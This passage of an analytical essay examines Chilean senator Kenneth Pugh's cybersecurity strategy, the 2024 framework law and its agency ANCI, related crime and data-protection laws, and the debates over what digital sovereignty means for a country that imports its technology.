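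The word "exponentially" is hard to defend. The Forum's rankings reflect what experts worry about, not how much damage attacks do. The white paper *Ciberseguridad* (Sims, Pugh and Lee, 2022) reported that attempted attacks in Latin America and the Caribbean rose by 600% in 2021, but that is a single year, and most attempts are automated and fail. It also cited a more useful figure from Chile's national crime survey, which found that 10.1% of urban households had been victims of cybercrime, such as online shopping fraud or identity theft. That is enough reason to act, whether or not the risk is growing exponentially.

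Pugh's scheme has several parts, and it is easiest to see how they fit together in a single transaction. Suppose that a woman in Valparaíso renews her driving licence online:

- Digital identity lets the municipality confirm that she is the person applying.
- Interoperability, meaning that public bodies' computer systems can exchange records, lets officials check her details with the civil registry without asking her for paper.
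- Data protection rules limit what officials can do with her records.
- Protection of critical infrastructure keeps the registry and the networks running during an attack.

If people doubt any of this, they will go back to queuing at the counter. Sims, Pugh and Lee therefore described cybersecurity as making a digital economy possible, not as slowing it down. In his neurorights speeches, by contrast, Pugh mostly wanted regulation to prevent harm.

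The scheme lists AI alongside 5G, cloud services and advanced robotics, and Pugh's slides give no separate reason for regulating it. The white paper adds only that Chile must protect democracy and the rule of law "in the era of artificial intelligence" from mass disinformation. The security argument therefore applies to AI mostly indirectly, because an AI system that handles public records needs the same identity checks and secure networks as other software. It is a good argument for guarding against theft and tampering, but it gives little reason to regulate a system that treats people unfairly without having been hacked.

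Linking public databases is convenient, but it can help an intruder move from one to the next. Senado de Chile's *Chile Digital 2035* (2022), the cybersecurity strategy that Pugh and Órdenes presented that year, recommended X-Road, a platform that Estonia first developed. X-Road reduces this danger because each public body keeps its own data and sends encrypted records on request. Pugh had been interested in Estonia for some time, and his slides for FLACSO Chile (2020) mention an official visit by its president.

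The strategy also called for a digital identity with built-in biometrics. In an article on Chile's digital identity, The Standard CIO (2025) objected that people can replace a stolen password but not their face. The strategy's second authentication factor would stop a thief from getting in with a copied face alone, but the person's facial data would still be exposed.

### A plan for three governments

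Pugh and Órdenes wanted the strategy to last twelve years and commit three consecutive governments. Chilean presidents serve four years and can't stand for immediate re-election, so a government has little reason to start work that will only produce results under its successors. Much of the strategy is work of that kind. It aims for 10,000 certified cybersecurity professionals by 2035, at least 30% of them women, and an incident response team for every critical sector by 2030.

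In Pugh's three-level planning model, a national political agreement sets twelve-year goals, each government turns them into a four-year programme, and the annual budget law sets that year's tasks. Congress could then check progress whenever it debates the budget. In a comment published by CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, Pugh praised the wider Chile Digital 2035 strategy as a long-term cross-party agreement that built trust through consensus.

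The diagnosis seems right, but a Senate strategy doesn't bind any president, and a government that loses interest can leave it out of the budget. The research target is also ambitious. Public and private spending on cybersecurity research and development was to reach 0.2% of GDP by 2030, while Chile spends only about 0.4% of GDP on all research and development.

### The three laws

Chile published Law 21.663, the Cybersecurity Framework Law, in its official gazette in April 2024. The law applies to public bodies and to companies that provide essential services, such as electricity, water, banking and health care. Both must take steps to prevent and manage attacks, and must send the government's response team a first alert within three hours of learning of a significant incident.

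ANCI can also designate "operators of vital importance", whose failure would seriously disrupt the country. They have heavier duties. According to PPU's *Minuta Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad* (2024), a law firm's summary, they must:

- obtain certification for their plans and review them periodically
- run drills and check their systems continuously
- warn people when an incident may have seriously compromised their information
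- appoint a cybersecurity delegate

Fines for these operators can reach 40,000 monthly tax units, roughly 2.8 billion pesos.

ANCI advises the president, writes the rules, checks compliance and imposes the fines. The duties it enforces apply before anyone has done harm, unlike the heavier sentences in Pugh's 2023 AI crime motion.

Three of the law's principles directly affect how far the state may go. Designers must build security and privacy into systems from the start and make them the default. Obligations and ANCI's powers must be necessary, and proportional to the risk and the possible social and economic impact. Everyone has the right to take the technical security measures they consider necessary, including encryption.

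Pugh's slides reproduce all eight of the bill's guiding principles, including the right to encryption, without comment, so they don't show which ones he cared about. Particular support for encryption would be interesting from a former director of naval intelligence, since intelligence services often want to read what people encrypt. The 2022 strategy also proposed registering SIM cards so that the authorities would know who owns them. This would make it harder for people to stay anonymous, although encryption would still hide what they say.

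Two other laws make up most of the rest of the scheme. Law 21.459 of 2022 replaced Chile's 1993 computer crime law and brought offences such as unlawful access and computer fraud into line with the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime. Law 21.719 of December 2024, which Congress set to take effect on 1 December 2026, modernises data protection and creates an agency to enforce it. It also lets people object to significant decisions that a machine makes about them without human involvement, such as the rejection of a job application.

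It is hard to say how much of this came from the Senate's own work. The Future Challenges committee's book on building cybersecurity in Chile brought together nearly 140 experts on subjects such as digital governance, specialised talent and online disinformation. Molina wrote that many of its ideas anticipated debates that later led to the framework law and ANCI. DCC Universidad de Chile's *La Agencia Nacional de Ciberseguridad* instead attributes the push for the agency to the 2022 leak from the armed forces' joint staff and the 2023 ransomware attacks on the technology companies IFX Networks and GTD. However, the 2022 strategy already mentions a cybersecurity governance bill, newly before Congress, that would create new bodies. These incidents probably made an existing proposal more urgent, and the book may have influenced its details more than the basic idea.

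### What Pugh means by digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty usually means a country's control over its own data, software, rules and digital infrastructure. In *Chile debe tener voz donde se escriben las reglas del ciberespacio*, written for the Chilean think tank AthenaLab, Pugh (2026) said that digital sovereignty rests on governance, infrastructure and cybersecurity, which depend on one another. This description does not specify how much control a country needs to count as sovereign.

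Pugh feared that Chile would accept, by default, rules that other countries had written. More than 35 states, including Brazil, Costa Rica and Colombia, have published their view of how international law applies in cyberspace, but Chile has not. He wanted the foreign ministry to write a Chilean position. He also wanted a permanent ambassador for cyber diplomacy and regular coordination between ministries and agencies. He thought none of this would need major legal reform.

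His most specific proposal concerns due diligence, a state's duty to stop others from using its territory for cyberattacks on foreign countries. Pugh argued that the duty should depend on each state's real technical capacity, because a middling country can't detect attacks as well as a great power. This seems fair, but it is less new than he suggested. The Tallinn Manual, an influential expert study of international law in cyberspace, already limits the duty to measures that are feasible in the circumstances. A looser standard could also encourage attackers to route attacks through weakly defended countries.

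The 2026 constitutional bill *Proyecto de reforma constitucional* (number 18.274-07) focuses more on foreign suppliers. Its five signatories, senators Núñez, Vodanovic, Moreira, Ossandón and Vial, define digital sovereignty as the republic's capacity to safeguard strategic digital assets, protect critical infrastructure, maintain essential functions and keep enough room to make autonomous decisions. They warn that relying on a few outside providers can create dependencies that are hard to replace. Pugh did not sign the bill, and no statement by him about it can be found.

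The senators' definition of digital sovereignty overlaps with Pugh's account on infrastructure and security, but it also includes independence. The definition appears only in their reasons for the reform. The proposed article would oblige the state to protect "digital sovereignty" without defining it, and would leave the special rules for critical infrastructure to later laws. The framework law already contains many such rules, so the reform might add little beyond a firmer constitutional basis for them.

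### Sovereignty with imported technology

Chile makes no advanced chips and buys most of its cloud services and AI models from abroad. If sovereignty means replacing all that, the aim looks hopeless. Montufar (2026) argued in *La trampa de la soberanía digital* that building its own AI infrastructure is the surest way for a country to fall a generation behind. *La soberanía digital* (2026), an opinion piece in El Español, complained that everyone in Europe venerates the idea but nobody wants to pay for it, and Europe is far richer than Chile. Any money Chile spent on a second-rate national cloud would also be unavailable for defending hospitals and power stations.

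Pugh does not appear to have answered this objection directly. He came closest in his 2026 article, where he wanted obligations to match a country's capacity and proposed sharing the work. An annual Ibero-American summit in Santiago would support a voluntary "digital shield", through which governments and companies would exchange information about threats in confidence. The 2022 strategy was also flexible about where data was stored, since it called for secure storage in Chile "or with similar protection".

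Together these suggest a modest kind of sovereignty, in which Chile sets its own rules, protects its systems and can recover from an attack while still buying foreign technology. The objection about cost does not rule this out. It also fits the advice in *Making digital sovereignty tractable* (Mügge, 2026), which calls digital sovereignty a catchphrase for many separate dependencies and recommends that governments deal with the most important ones first. For example, Chile could keep a working copy of its civil registry without training a national AI model.

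But modest sovereignty gives little protection when a foreign government cuts off access to technology. In June 2026 a directive from the Trump administration closed access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even strong cybersecurity in Chile would not have prevented a similar cut-off there. Agenda Pública (2026) reported that the technology expert Emilio García took the directive as a sign that Europe should seek autonomy in every layer of technology.

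The white paper makes this gap worse. Sims and colleagues wanted the framework law to require strict "technological neutrality", under which no supplier gains or loses because of its country of origin. They warned that relying on anything other than technical evidence would entangle cybersecurity in geopolitical interests. The United States and Britain were then keeping the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks, which the white paper's principle would have ruled out. Neutrality helps to keep prices down and can prevent protectionism. But even if a supplier's equipment passes every technical test, its home government may still order it to stop serving Chile, and a country that cares about sovereignty has to take that risk into account.

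UNOFAR's *Cables submarinos y geopolítica del siglo XXI* (2026) argues that Chile preferred the Humboldt cable, which will link South America with Oceania and Asia-Pacific, to a direct connection with China mainly for reasons of digital sovereignty, strategic alignment and geopolitical risk. Google is a partner in Humboldt, so Chile was largely choosing which foreigners to depend on. Pugh's 2026 article, which refers to strategic interests, is closer to this way of thinking than the white paper was. He may have changed his mind, or his co-authors may have cared more about neutrality than he did.

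A separate worry is who gains control at home. York and Galperin (2026) noted in *Digital Sovereignty* that governments across much of the world use the term to argue for greater control over data and communications infrastructure. Pugh had reason to share this concern, since he had warned against a police state in his 2020 speech on neurotechnology, but he didn't raise it in the AthenaLab article.

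### Can Chile be an example?

In May 2022 Actualidad Jurídica published an interview with Pugh, headlined with his claim that Chile could be an example of a country that had digitised and understood the need to do so securely. The encyclopaedia entry *Kenneth Pugh Olavarría* lists the interview and a Senate report on his presentation of the framework law to the Mexican Senate in November 2024.

In 2022 the claim can only have been a hope. Chile ranked 74th in the International Telecommunication Union's 2020 cybersecurity index, behind Brazil, Mexico, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic, according to Senado de Chile, and it had neither the framework law nor ANCI. Four months after the interview, hackers published hundreds of thousands of emails from the armed forces' joint staff. The journalist María Jesús Coloma (2024), in *Implementación, integrantes de las agencias y coordinación*, quoted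 Pugh as conceding that although Chile was very advanced in digital transformation, "in cybersecurity we were behind".

The laws passed since then are an achievement, and Chile met the strategy's 2025 deadline for creating both agencies, at least formally. But the Union had already named Chile's legal framework as a strength in 2020. The main weaknesses were technical measures and the capacity to implement them, which new laws alone don't fix.

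The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile frente al avance de los ciberataques* (2026), an academic called the framework law historic because it had turned security from a technical matter into a legal responsibility, with significant fines and a duty to report incidents. The headline described Chile as better prepared but more exposed. In *De la normativa a la estrategia* (2026), Amigo, a colleague of Pugh's at AthenaLab, wrote that Chile was still consolidating its cybersecurity institutions and argued that complying with rules was not enough when foreign powers were already positioning themselves inside critical networks.

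No official ANCI figures can be found for 2025 or 2026 that show whether attacks now do less damage or whether operators report on time. Secrecy may be part of the reason. Pugh showed the municipalities a bill with an article that made the information held by ANCI and the state's response teams secret. Secrecy is sensible for a list of a power company's weak points, which would help attackers. Totals of incidents, response times and fines would help them much less, and other countries would need those figures before copying the law.

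By June 2026 Pugh was making a more modest claim, that Chile's cybersecurity system was advanced "by regional standards". In the same article, he complained that Brazil, Costa Rica and Colombia had published a position on international law in cyberspace before Chile.
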